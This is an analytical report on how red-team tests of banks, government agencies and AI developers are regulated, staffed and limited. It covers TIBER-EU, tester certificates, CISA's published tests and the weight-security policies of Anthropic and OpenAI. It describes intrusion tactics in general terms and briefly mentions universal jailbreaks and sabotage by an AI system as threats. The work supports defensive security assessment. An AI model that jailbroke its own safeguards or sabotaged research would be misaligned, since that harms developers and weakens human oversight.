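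One drawback of supervision is that it gives a bank's control team some reason to prefer scenarios that will not embarrass the bank. The head of that team chooses the scenarios, and after a test of a large bank, the ECB's supervisors assess the results and the remediation plan. The ECB tries to weaken this incentive by treating the test as a learning exercise and encouraging authorities to keep test managers out of the bank's regular supervision while the test is running. It can't remove the incentive completely, which is one reason the authority's approval of the scenarios matters.

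### Safety, fixed dates and familiar attackers

Using live systems makes a test more realistic but less safe. Testers could crash a payment system or expose customers' data, so the rules forbid them to deliberately disrupt critical functions, make uncontrolled changes to data or attack systems outside the scope. TIBER-EU contracts should also rule out blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. The framework allows physical break-ins and entering the bank under false pretences where the law permits. But the ban on bribery is a serious limitation for anyone worried about capable criminals or states, since RAND's experts thought bribery would probably work even for OC3 attackers.

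The defenders face restrictions as well, though they don't know it. If they respond to the attack by shutting down critical servers or calling the police, the control team is supposed to step in to keep the test from causing a real crisis. As a result, nobody finds out how the defenders' most drastic response would have affected the attacker or the bank.

Time is another constraint, because the team has to fit at least three scenarios into the test. Three scenarios run one after another in a 12-week test get an average of four weeks each. Twelve weeks is still long compared with the one- or two-week exercises that DOT&E criticised, and the rules allow longer tests. The ECB describes TIBER tests as snapshots, and a bank may not have another test for three years.

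Most scenarios are based on known attackers. The ECB tells intelligence providers to use ATT&CK to describe an attacker's methods, so the scenarios can have the same gaps as that catalogue. The ECB also tells providers to forecast what an attacker will try next rather than rely only on the past. Testers may combine methods from several groups or improvise. The bank may also include one scenario, known as "scenario X", that does not come from current threat intelligence, to try out methods that nobody has yet seen. No more than one is allowed, and its realism depends on how well the testers can guess what an unknown attacker would do.

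## What tester certificates and track records show

A bank can't measure a red team's skill before hiring it, so it has to judge the team by its members' certificates, their employer's accreditation and their earlier work. An AI company looking for the "elite" external team that RAND recommends has the same problem. Someone still has to decide whether testers with these credentials are comparable to a particular attacker.

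### What the examinations involve

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a penetration-testing certificate from the training company OffSec. Candidates connect to a practice network and have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines under remote supervision. Three machines are separate targets, and the other three form a small company-style network. OffSec supplies a username and password for that network, as if an intruder had already got in. To pass, candidates need 70 points out of 100. They have another 24 hours to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack.

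OffSec wants to test the candidate's own skill, so it bans commercial tools, mass vulnerability scanners, AI chatbots and help from other people. Candidates may use attack code that others have published.

The OSCP never expires. Since November 2024, people who pass the exam also receive the OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless they pass a recertification or other qualifying exam, or complete OffSec's continuing education programme. A CV that lists only "OSCP" may therefore refer to an exam taken many years ago.

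CREST, a UK-based non-profit organisation, certifies individual testers and accredits companies. Four of its exams cover the range from beginner to red-team manager:

| Certificate | What candidates do | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner Security Analyst (CPSA) | Answer 120 multiple-choice questions | 2 hours | Closed book |
| Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) | Find and exploit known vulnerabilities in networks and simple web applications | 2.5 hours | Supplied computer; candidates need a valid CPSA |
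| Certified Red Team Specialist (CCRTS) | Take a written exam, then attack a practice company network | 3 hours for each part | Written part closed book; practical part on supplied machines, with files that candidates may upload beforehand |
| Certified Red Team Manager (CCRTM) | Take two written exams on planning and running a red-team test | 3 hours for each part | Closed book |

The CPSA and the CCRTS are valid for three years, according to CREST and its *CCRTS FAQs*. The CCRTS comes closest to a threat-led test. Candidates receive a pack describing the threat actor, its methods and the goals of the attack, and part of their mark depends on whether the defences detect them. They need only half the marks in that part, compared with two thirds in the others, so a candidate can presumably pass after being detected several times.

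CREST recommends about 10,000 hours of experience for its highest level but does not require it. Neither red-team exam now has any prerequisites, though CREST (2022) required candidates for the specialist exam, which then had a different name, to hold its infrastructure certificate first. Even so, the Bank of England requires both red-team certificates when it accredits providers for CBEST.

### Accredited companies and the CHECK scheme

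CREST also accredits testing companies. DNV, an accredited company, says in *We are CREST accredited* that auditors examine a firm's operating procedures, testing approaches and security measures. TrustedSec, another accredited firm, mentions continuing training and regular audits. CREST's *Complaints Process Company* (2022) requires companies to give every client their complaints procedure and to cooperate if CREST investigates a complaint. Accreditation is useful evidence that a firm is well run, but weaker evidence about a particular test, because a customer may not get the firm's best people.

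The UK government's scheme, CHECK, covers both companies and individuals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs it for penetration tests of government, public-sector and critical national systems. Until November 2024, testers qualified through approved exams. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), they now need a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, at "Principal" level for team leaders and "Practitioner" level for other members. Everyone on the team also needs security clearance.

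To stay in the CHECK scheme, companies must carry out CHECK tests regularly, report to the NCSC every year and keep a current certificate for the security of their own systems. The NCSC also samples their work at random throughout the year. These samples are better evidence than an exam in one respect, because they are reports on real systems.

A test under the NCSC's CHECK scheme is a conventional penetration test. Testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope, and they keep the customer informed of which tests they are carrying out. A company could do this very well without ever having to evade alert defenders. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) also warns that the agency has not assessed any member's ability to research specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems. The owner of a power station would need to verify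 that separately.

### What threat-led tests require of people

The EU's rules for threat-led tests of banks combine certificates with experience. They come from DORA itself, the European Commission's regulation and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025). Only the first two are binding:

| Requirement for external testers | Source | Binding under DORA? |
|---|---|---|
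| Highest suitability and reputability, and specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming | DORA, Article 27 | Yes |
| Certification by an accreditation body in a member state, or adherence to a formal code of conduct or ethical framework | DORA, Article 27 | Yes |
| Independent assurance or an audit report on how the testers manage risk | DORA, Article 27 | Yes |
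| Insurance that covers misconduct and negligence | DORA, Article 27, and the regulation, Article 7 | Yes |
| A manager with at least 5 years' experience and two testers with at least 2 years each | Regulation, Article 7 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Five references, and at least five earlier assignments between the team's members | Regulation, Article 7 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Detailed CVs and copies of appropriate certificates | Regulation, Article 7 | Yes, with exceptions |
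| Background checks before employment | ECB guidance | No |
| Certificates that rigorously test a range of attack skills | ECB guidance | No |
| A research capability, shown for example by published vulnerabilities | ECB guidance | No |

The firm that supplies the threat intelligence must meet similar rules, with three references and a team of at least two.

DORA lets testers rely on a code of conduct instead of certification, according to the wording reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing* and on the legal website Springlex (2022). Such codes mostly concern professional behaviour. For example, the headings in CREST's *Code of Conduct Exam Candidates* (2024) include competence, client interests, ethics and responsible reporting. In June 2024 somebody asked the EU's financial supervisors whether following industry testing standards would be enough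 for testers without formal certificates. *DORA 100* (2024), the page for that question on the website of EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, lists the question as rejected.

The European Commission's regulation narrows this option by requiring external testers to provide copies of certificates that are appropriate by "recognised market standards", though it doesn't name any. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire a team that does not meet the regulation's staffing rules if the bank takes suitable measures against the extra risk. This exception does not cover the requirements in DORA itself.

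These minimums are modest for a team that may have to represent a foreign intelligence service. Three people with five assignments between them average fewer than two each. The assignments need not include a threat-led test of a bank, and the three people need not have worked together before. The ECB suggests asking for more, including three references for the manager from threat-led tests, at least one of which they worked on as manager or deputy. The team may also bring in outside specialists, such as a programmer, who need only pass the background check.

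The rules make more sense as safety measures. The ECB says its requirements are stringent because inexperienced testers could harm the bank, and the Commission gives a similar reason. Experience, insurance and good references help show that a team will not crash a payment system. A real attacker doesn't need to be so careful, and a bank may reasonably choose a cautious team over a more aggressive one that would match the attacker better.

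### From a certificate to a match

A certificate holder has met a set standard at least once. OffSec and CREST publish their pass marks but no figures on how certificate holders perform afterwards. No published study appears to compare certified testers with others against real targets. Such a study would be difficult because clients seldom publish results and nobody knows how many weaknesses a tester missed.

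The ECB tells banks to check whether an exam required candidates to perform technical tasks or only answer multiple-choice questions, whether it was supervised, and whether the certificate expires. By these criteria, the OSCP+ and the CCRTS are better evidence of attack skill than the CPSA. An OSCP+ holder has broken into several machines alone and under supervision, which is a reasonable minimum to expect of a junior tester. The ECB still advises against relying on certificates alone.

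OffSec awards OSCP candidates points for taking control of machines but none for remaining unnoticed. Candidates can restore machines to their original state up to 24 times, and can renew that allowance once, so a clumsy attempt does them little harm, whereas on a live network it might alert the defenders. Candidates also know that every machine has a way in, while a red team at a bank may have to decide after a fruitless month whether to continue without knowing if one exists.

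Candidates also work alone. An operation in RAND's OC3 tier involves ten people, who have to divide the work and avoid exposing one another. Three testers with excellent certificates may never have worked together this way. The CCRTM tests coordination only through written answers.

Certificates also reveal little about a tester's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities. The CRT tests known ones, and an OSCP candidate can pass with other people's attack code. OffSec's separate certificates in exploit development are more relevant, but even they can't show that the holder would find a new flaw in a bank's particular software. Passing an exam also doesn't give a tester a state's stock of zero-days or its power to intercept communications.

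A pass also doesn't show how far a tester's ability exceeds the pass mark. OffSec reports only pass or fail, so someone who barely passed and one of the best hackers in the world receive the same certificate. Most of the difference between a competent professional and a top state operator lies above the pass mark. The lack of a certificate is also weak evidence that someone lacks skill, since Karger and Schell broke into Multics decades before any of these exams existed.

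### The leaked CREST examination material

The ECB also warns banks that people can sometimes find an exam's questions and answers online. CREST had this problem in August 2020, when files carrying the name of NCC Group, a large British testing company and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. The files included multiple-choice questions with answers, and a file of notes containing the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020), reposted from The Register, reported that CREST suspended its infrastructure and web application exams for up to a month to review them. These were senior exams, and their certificates are valid for three years (CREST, 2022).

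*CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) describes CREST's inquiry, for which it appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The investigator found 25 files of concern among about 400 and interviewed 22 people in confidence. The NCSC carried out its own investigation. In August 2021 CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had written notes based on them.

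CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer of those involved and imposed new security and process requirements, but decided the case did not justify expulsion. The inquiry found no evidence that the company knew of or approved the conduct, or that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and emphasised both findings. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

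CREST reported no anomalies to suggest that candidates had benefited unfairly, but this doesn't rule out an advantage, because a few people who passed narrowly with the help of notes might not have produced an anomaly. Outsiders also can't check the investigator's reasoning in full. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) recounts that CREST said in May 2021 it would keep the complete report confidential to protect those who gave information, and that several people in the industry told The Register they feared CREST was burying the matter.

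CREST's independence was also open to question. Its chair was a director at NCC Group, though he withdrew from the investigation. A panel elected by CREST's member companies considered the investigator's report and made the recommendations. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, pointed out that all members pay the same fee, so a large company has no extra financial influence. That answers the suspicion that CREST favoured NCC Group in particular, but its members still share an interest in protecting the value of their certificates.

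The affair is weak evidence about people who hold CREST certificates today. The breaches date from 2012 to 2014, and CREST has since changed its exams and now searches the web for leaked material. But at least six years passed before the breaches became public, and a customer who relied on a CREST certificate in the meantime had no way of knowing about them.

### Track record as evidence

A testing firm's earlier work is more relevant to a customer than its testers' certificates, because at least some of that work involved real targets. The ECB suggests asking the firm whether it has published vulnerabilities, found weaknesses in similar environments, attacked live core financial systems or imitated the most advanced attackers. It also wants the firm to give examples and evidence.

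Published research is the easiest part of a track record to verify, since anyone can read it and the vendor may have confirmed the flaw. It is also direct evidence of the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities, which most exams do not test. NCC Group counted more than 237 publications by its researchers in 2021, including 68 conference presentations and 31 new tools. That record belongs to the whole company, but a customer gets a team of perhaps three or four people. Unless the researchers who found the flaws are on that team, or will at least help it, their discoveries are poor evidence of what the team can do. The subject of the research also matters, since work on drones is less relevant to a bank than work on mainframes. A sparse public record can also mislead, because a firm may keep its best tools and findings for use in tests.

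Former government service is harder to assess. Someone who has planned operations for an intelligence agency may know how long such an agency waits, what risks it accepts and when it gives up. Public threat reports contain little of this, so that person can make a team considerably more realistic. However, a CV may give only an employer and dates, and secrecy laws usually prevent the person from explaining whether the work was brilliant or routine. The knowledge also becomes outdated, and the person can't bring the agency's tools. Security clearance doesn't help much, because it shows that a government trusted the person with secrets rather than that they were skilled at obtaining them.

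The most relevant record would be a team's results against comparable targets, but even these need context. A firm that has broken into nine of its last ten clients may be very skilled, or its clients may have been easy targets or given it generous leg-ups. To interpret a failed attack, a customer needs to know what share of weak systems the team would break into. The firm's record gives only its success rate across all clients, because nobody knows whether the tenth client was secure or the team missed something.

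A second team could provide some evidence about what the first one missed. The ECB strongly recommends hiring a different provider for each test, mainly to get a fresh view. If the new team quickly finds a serious weakness that was already there during the previous test, the previous team's failure deserves less weight. But the tests may be three years apart, and the bank will have changed many of its systems by then.

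Confidentiality makes most of these results hard to check. The ECB asks for examples of earlier tests, but it also wants contracts that forbid testers to use what they learned for anyone else and that provide for destroying sensitive information. These restrictions are sensible, because a detailed account of how a team got into one bank could help criminals do the same. They also mean a new client usually hears about past tests from referees the testing firm has chosen. A referee can confirm that a test took place and that the team was careful and professional, but probably can't say what the team overlooked.

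Some public bodies see enough tests to compare teams, but they don't share the comparison. The NCSC collects reports on most CHECK tests and shares its assessments only with the company concerned. The ECB does not let test managers give banks commercial advice on which provider to choose. Regulators have good reason not to promote particular firms, but as a result each bank has to find out for itself which teams are good.

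The bank can still question the testers itself, as the ECB recommends. The bank can ask for the names and exact roles of the people who will do the work, a sample report and a presentation of similar projects. A knowledgeable interviewer may learn more from this than from certificates. Without such an interviewer, the bank will find it difficult to tell whether a persuasive team is also capable.

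## The team's time, money and access compared with the attacker's

Even skilled testers work under a contract that limits their time, their budget and what they may do. Under EU rules, a bank's test normally needs at least a manager and two testers, who attack for at least 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks in total. An operation in RAND's OC4 tier, with 100 people working for a year, has 5,200 person-weeks, about 140 times more. The comparison is crude because some of those 100 people would be doing other work, such as recruiting informants. A bank can also give its testers information that an attacker would have to collect. But the comparison gives a rough idea of how large a difference in labor that information has to make up for.

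### How long intruders stay

The usual measure of an intruder's persistence is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives figures from the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The table sets them beside the length of some tests and one famous intrusion:

| Test or intrusion | Duration |
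|---|---|
| Median intrusion of any kind, 2025 | 14 days |
| Shortest active test of a bank under EU rules | 84 days |
| Median espionage intrusion, 2025 | 122 days |
| Secret part of a US government test of a federal agency, 2023 | About 5 months |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network devices | Nearly 400 days |
| Volt Typhoon's access to some US networks | At least 5 years |

The overall median dwell time is a poor standard for a team imitating spies. Criminals who want a ransom usually act fast and then announce themselves, which lowers the median. The median has risen from 11 days a year earlier, and Mandiant links the rise to intruders who stay longer by hiding in devices at the edge of a network, where security software seldom runs.

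Dwell time and test length are also measured from different points. Dwell time begins when the intruder gets in, but a test's 12 weeks include the time the testers spend trying to get in. If that takes them five weeks, they have only seven left in which to stay hidden.

A short test can also miss weaknesses that appear only with time. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. When a 12-week test ends, the defenders still have records of its first day and can work out how the testers got in. Kutscher points out that they can't do this after a 400-day intrusion, because they have already deleted those records.

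The figures cover only discovered intrusions that Mandiant worked on. They leave out the spies who hide best, so the true median for espionage is probably longer. RAND stated in 2024 that most advanced persistent threats last for years before discovery. That may be right, but it cites a 2017 study of zero-days, which measured how long software flaws stayed secret, not how long intruders stayed hidden.

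Official findings on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, are better evidence of long stays. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, transport and water companies, and the agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt their services in a future crisis. An attacker with that aim mostly has to wait without being noticed. A red team with a three-month contract can show that it stayed hidden for three months, but it can only guess whether it would have stayed hidden through years of software updates, staff changes and new monitoring.

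### What a state already owns

Budgets are harder to compare than time, partly because testing firms seldom publish their prices. For the attackers, RAND collected a few public figures on the size of state programmes:

- US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to the Washington Post.
- The Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and another $2.6 billion to training.
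- In 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.
- North Korea allegedly spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. RAND's source is a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings.

These figures are old, and some are little more than hearsay. RAND does not divide the Pentagon's money between attack and defence. The figures also describe whole programmes, so a company can't use them to estimate what it would face in a single operation. But they show that a state can spread the cost of its tools and training over many operations, and RAND bases an important argument on this.

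Analysts often judge how secure a system is by estimating what it would cost to break in. RAND gives the example of an estimate that an exploit for running code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the exploit can reuse it for far less. If the state uses it in ten operations, the average cost is $50,000 each, and an eleventh operation would add almost nothing to the total. A testing firm that bought the exploit for one client would have to charge that client the full $500,000 or find other clients to share the cost.

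The price of a single attack therefore understates what a state can do. The same is true of RAND's tiers, whose budgets exclude earlier spending. A red team with $10 million would have the budget of the largest OC4 operation, but it might have to spend much of the money building things the state already owns.

RAND acknowledges, however, that each time an attacker reuses a tool, it risks revealing a flaw that would have been valuable in other operations. A state therefore has good reason to save its best tools for the targets it cares about most, and a company of minor interest may never face them. Any red team can afford some useful tools, such as a $180 USB cable RAND mentions that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

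Zero-days are the clearest case of prior investment. In RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, or working attack code, from a private group of vulnerability researchers. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. After finding a flaw, the researchers typically needed only 22 days to write a working exploit.

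Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one group and end in 2016, and both software and the methods of searching it for flaws have changed a great deal since then. Newer data instead measure when exploitation begins. According to Kutscher, attackers in 2025 began exploiting vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the vendor released a fix. This is evidence that zero-day use is common, but an average can hide large differences between flaws, and it does not show how long the attackers had held a flaw before they used it. RAND still expected capable attackers in 2024 to have several unreported vulnerabilities at any time, partly because people had reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic.

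If developing an exploit still takes roughly 22 days, a good tester who finds a new flaw early in a 12-week test has time to exploit it. The tester may struggle to find a flaw in the right product before the contract ends, whereas a state can choose from a stock of flaws it already has. Testing firms, unlike states, also tend to use up their stock by publishing flaws to demonstrate their skill, which lets vendors fix them.

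### What inside access can replace

Organisations make up for some of these differences by giving the testers access. Design documents and source code can replace months of reconnaissance. RAND advises companies at SL3 to allow for attackers who have spent more time studying a system than its developers have. Three testers can't do that in 12 weeks, but they can learn a lot from the developers' documents. In an "assume breach" test, the testers start with an employee's login or control of a computer inside the network, so they don't have to break in first.

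A head start like this can be realistic. Kutscher reports that 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 30% of the ransomware operations, began with access from an earlier compromise. Criminal groups have become specialised, so one may break in and another take over. The median time between the two is 22 seconds. The second group doesn't need to be good at breaking in, so a red team that imitates it can reasonably start inside the network.

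The starting point has to resemble the attacker's, though. Testers usually start with an ordinary office computer or account, which organisations tend to monitor best. The spies Kutscher describes prefer routers and other edge devices, where they can sometimes intercept passwords and sensitive data without going further into the network. Defenders who quickly catch a team on an office computer have shown that they monitor those computers, but they might still miss a spy who never uses one.

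Some of the attacker's advantages are much harder to give the testers. An organisation can't tell its testers about a flaw it doesn't know exists. It can give them control of a machine that an attacker might break into using such a flaw, but then somebody has to guess which machine to choose, and nobody learns whether the defenders would have noticed the break-in.

An employee's login is also only a partial substitute for a bribed employee. Testers can use it to do whatever the account allows, but a real accomplice could explain how the office works, vouch for a stranger or warn the attacker about an investigation. The employee might instead refuse the bribe and report it, and a test that starts with the login doesn't show how likely that is.

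Supply-chain attacks raise a similar problem. If an organisation lets its testers start from a supplier's connection, it can learn how much damage a compromised supplier could do. It still won't know how easily an attacker could compromise the supplier, and the whole attack may depend on that step.

### What testers may not do

An organisation can generally give permission only for attacks on things it controls. According to RAND, a break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had released a fix more than two years earlier. Starting the attack took no rare skill, but a red team hired by LastPass would normally have needed the employee's consent to attack that computer, and asking for it would have revealed the test.

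Contracts can also rule out methods that would harm people, as TIBER-EU tests do with bribery and threats. States face few such limits, especially abroad. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect its model weights if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use the power of the state against it, and no client could authorise a red team to imitate that power fully.

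A government team may have more freedom. US law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal civilian systems with or without permission from the agency being tested. In one test, CISA moved from the agency's network into that of a federal partner organisation. CISA notes that assessments rarely cover such routes, partly because of legal agreements and questions about who owns the network, although advanced attackers value them. So when a private team fails to get in, an untested route through a partner is one of the more likely ways for a real attacker to succeed.

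Unlike attackers, testers also have a duty to their client. They can't responsibly leave a dangerous vulnerability open for months while they use it, because someone else may find it too. In two of its published tests, CISA promptly reported the vulnerability its team had used to get in, and in one of them this report led the defenders to start looking for the team.

### CISA's tests in practice

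CISA tests federal agencies and, on request, other organisations such as infrastructure operators. It sometimes publishes detailed accounts of what happened. CISA (2023) describes a test from the previous year. CISA later described a 2023 test under its SILENTSHIELD programme, which imitates long state operations without warning the defenders. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, covers a third:

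| | Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 (SILENTSHIELD) | Infrastructure organisation, published 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | Unspecified | A sophisticated state, then a wider range of attackers | Unspecified |
| Length | 3 months | About 8 months, of which 3 were in cooperation with the defenders | About 3 months |
| What the team reached | Computers connected to two sensitive systems, but neither system | The whole Windows network, its most sensitive servers and a partner organisation | The Windows network and some sensitive systems, but not the industrial equipment |
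| What the defenders noticed | Nothing | Scattered signs that nobody put together | Much of the activity on Linux machines, but little on Windows |

None of the three tests imitated a named threat actor. The accounts also give no staff numbers or budgets, so a reader can compare only the team's time and access with an attacker's.

In the 2022 test, the team was still making progress when its time ran out. A request for a second proof of identity kept it out of one sensitive system, and the secret phase ended before it could look for a way round. The team had what CISA calls a "seemingly viable plan" for reaching the other system, but no time to carry it out. Nobody had detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response, so a real attacker could have carried on. Yet the organisation could truthfully have told customers that a government red team had failed to reach either target in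 three months.

The third test met a similar limit. The team took over some administrators' computers, hoping somebody would connect them to more sensitive networks, but lost access after waiting several weeks. Later it got into a screen for monitoring the industrial equipment but, with little time left, went no further. It had also found no way to take over the equipment, so more time might not have helped.

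SILENTSHIELD was much closer in length to a state operation. The team worked in secret for five months, longer than the median espionage intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025. It used more than seven remote-control tools, including some of its own, so defenders who found one would not automatically find the rest. But the team imitated a state for only part of that time. Once it had reached its first goals, it deliberately became easier to notice, and it left the system logs intact so the defenders could reconstruct the attack later.

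CISA concludes that the team remained undetected throughout this phase, although the defenders had collected a fair amount of evidence without realising that it all belonged to one attack. Security software blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network traffic without the security centre's knowledge. The team could see them searching, so it moved its tools and carried on.

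The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA's red team used different methods and got past nearly all of the defenders' detection. This is unusually direct evidence of a poor match. The earlier exercises had taught the defenders to recognise their own testers, so a good score against those testers would have been weak evidence that they could detect an attacker who used different methods.

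The SILENTSHIELD team's success does not prove that it was as capable as a state. It first got in through a known flaw that the agency had not fixed, and later found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file. An attacker with far fewer resources than a state might have done much of this.

In the third test, CISA's duty to report serious weaknesses changed the result. The team had got in through a backdoor that CISA believes was left over from earlier, authorised security testing. After CISA reported it, the defenders searched for the team and removed it from all but four machines. The few insiders who knew about the test then agreed with the team that the defenders should stop blocking it and only report what they saw. A state would have given no warning, but it would also have had to get back in without help. Nobody can say with confidence how the test would have ended without either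 intervention.

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two more tests, run at the same time against a government organisation and a water utility. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's information-sharing body, describes the methods as nearly identical. It is therefore reasonable to credit much of the difference in results to the defenders, though two organisations are a very small sample.

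The government organisation never noticed the attack. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the testers read the security staff's email and watched them receive alerts without acting on them. Thousands of false alarms had hidden the real ones. At the water utility, three people clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Insiders then gave the testers a computer with the access they would have had if nobody had caught them.

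From that computer, the team took control of the utility's Windows network. It also gained access to every employee's email (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*). The defenders caught the team again at a machine on the route to the industrial control network. WaterISAC credits their success to knowing what normal activity looked like and having the authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget.

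Starks reported that the utility had passed, while Paganini reported that CISA had fully compromised it. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different attackers. The utility did very well against an attacker who had to get in by email, but much worse against one who was already inside, as someone with a zero-day or an accomplice might be. The second case may well matter more, since Kutscher found that email phishing started only 6% of intrusions in 2025, compared with 32% for software exploits.

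## What AI companies publish about the attackers they can resist

CISA reports how long each of its test attacks lasted, what help the testers received and how far they got. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish policies about their own security. These describe the protections each company will maintain as its models become more dangerous, and sometimes the attackers those protections should stop. A company must decide which attacker it needs to resist before a red team can match that attacker.

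### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every leading AI developer should do. The second list involves much stronger attackers:

| What the AI system can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Whom the whole industry should be able to withstand |
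|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current "ASL-3" protections | Individuals and relatively small teams, including opportunistic thieves of model weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Well-funded and well-staffed groups, which probably requires roughly SL4 |
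| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for threats | Groups backed by leading states, which probably requires roughly SL4, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3.

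In the second row, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need SL4 but promises only ASL-3 or better for itself. It explains the difference as a collective action problem, because if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. Anthropic used to promise a pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre.

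Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures. Otherwise the right-hand column is advice, so "SL4" in the policy is not a claim about Anthropic's defences.

Anthropic's recommendation is also one level below SL5, which the SL5 Task Force is aiming for in roughly the situation described in the third row. A red team equivalent to OC4 would therefore be strong enough for Anthropic's recommendation, read literally, but too weak for the Task Force's standard.

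Anthropic adds that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and governments inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A rival state could therefore stop counting as an attacker by joining, even though its intelligence agency would be as capable as before.

### The attackers Anthropic excludes

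Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights, according to a summary of an earlier Anthropic policy. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that this security has to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. It then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

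Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. For biological and chemical weapons, it was concerned that many people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees would be able to steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, it was considering sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing weights.

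This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the first argument depends on the thief keeping the model private. If one employee copied the weights and published them, many people would immediately have a model without safeguards.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading developer could defend against these attackers and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

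An admission like this makes the remaining claim easier to test, because Anthropic's testers would have to match capable criminals, which an ordinary commercial team might manage, but not a state. But a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, because OC3 includes insiders, some of whom could well count as the sophisticated insiders that ASL-3 excludes.

### OpenAI's controls and unnamed adversaries

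OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Models that reach High must have security controls that include layered defences, encrypted data, strict limits on access and staff on call around the clock. OpenAI says its security is designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an employee to a foreign intelligence service.

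It also aligns its practices with standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue of controls. These help an auditor check what a company has installed and how well it manages its security, but they do not rank attackers. A red team hired under the framework would have no stated attacker tier to match.

OpenAI promises more security testing than Anthropic. It commits to red-team exercises against its corporate, research and product systems, penetration testing during software development, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and regular third-party audits. It also promises to publish periodic summaries of findings, repairs and key measurements. It sets no minimum for the red team's size, time or access.

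In 2025 the framework had no security standard for Critical models. OpenAI instead promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified one. That promise became relevant in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, stronger encryption and protection for weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls.

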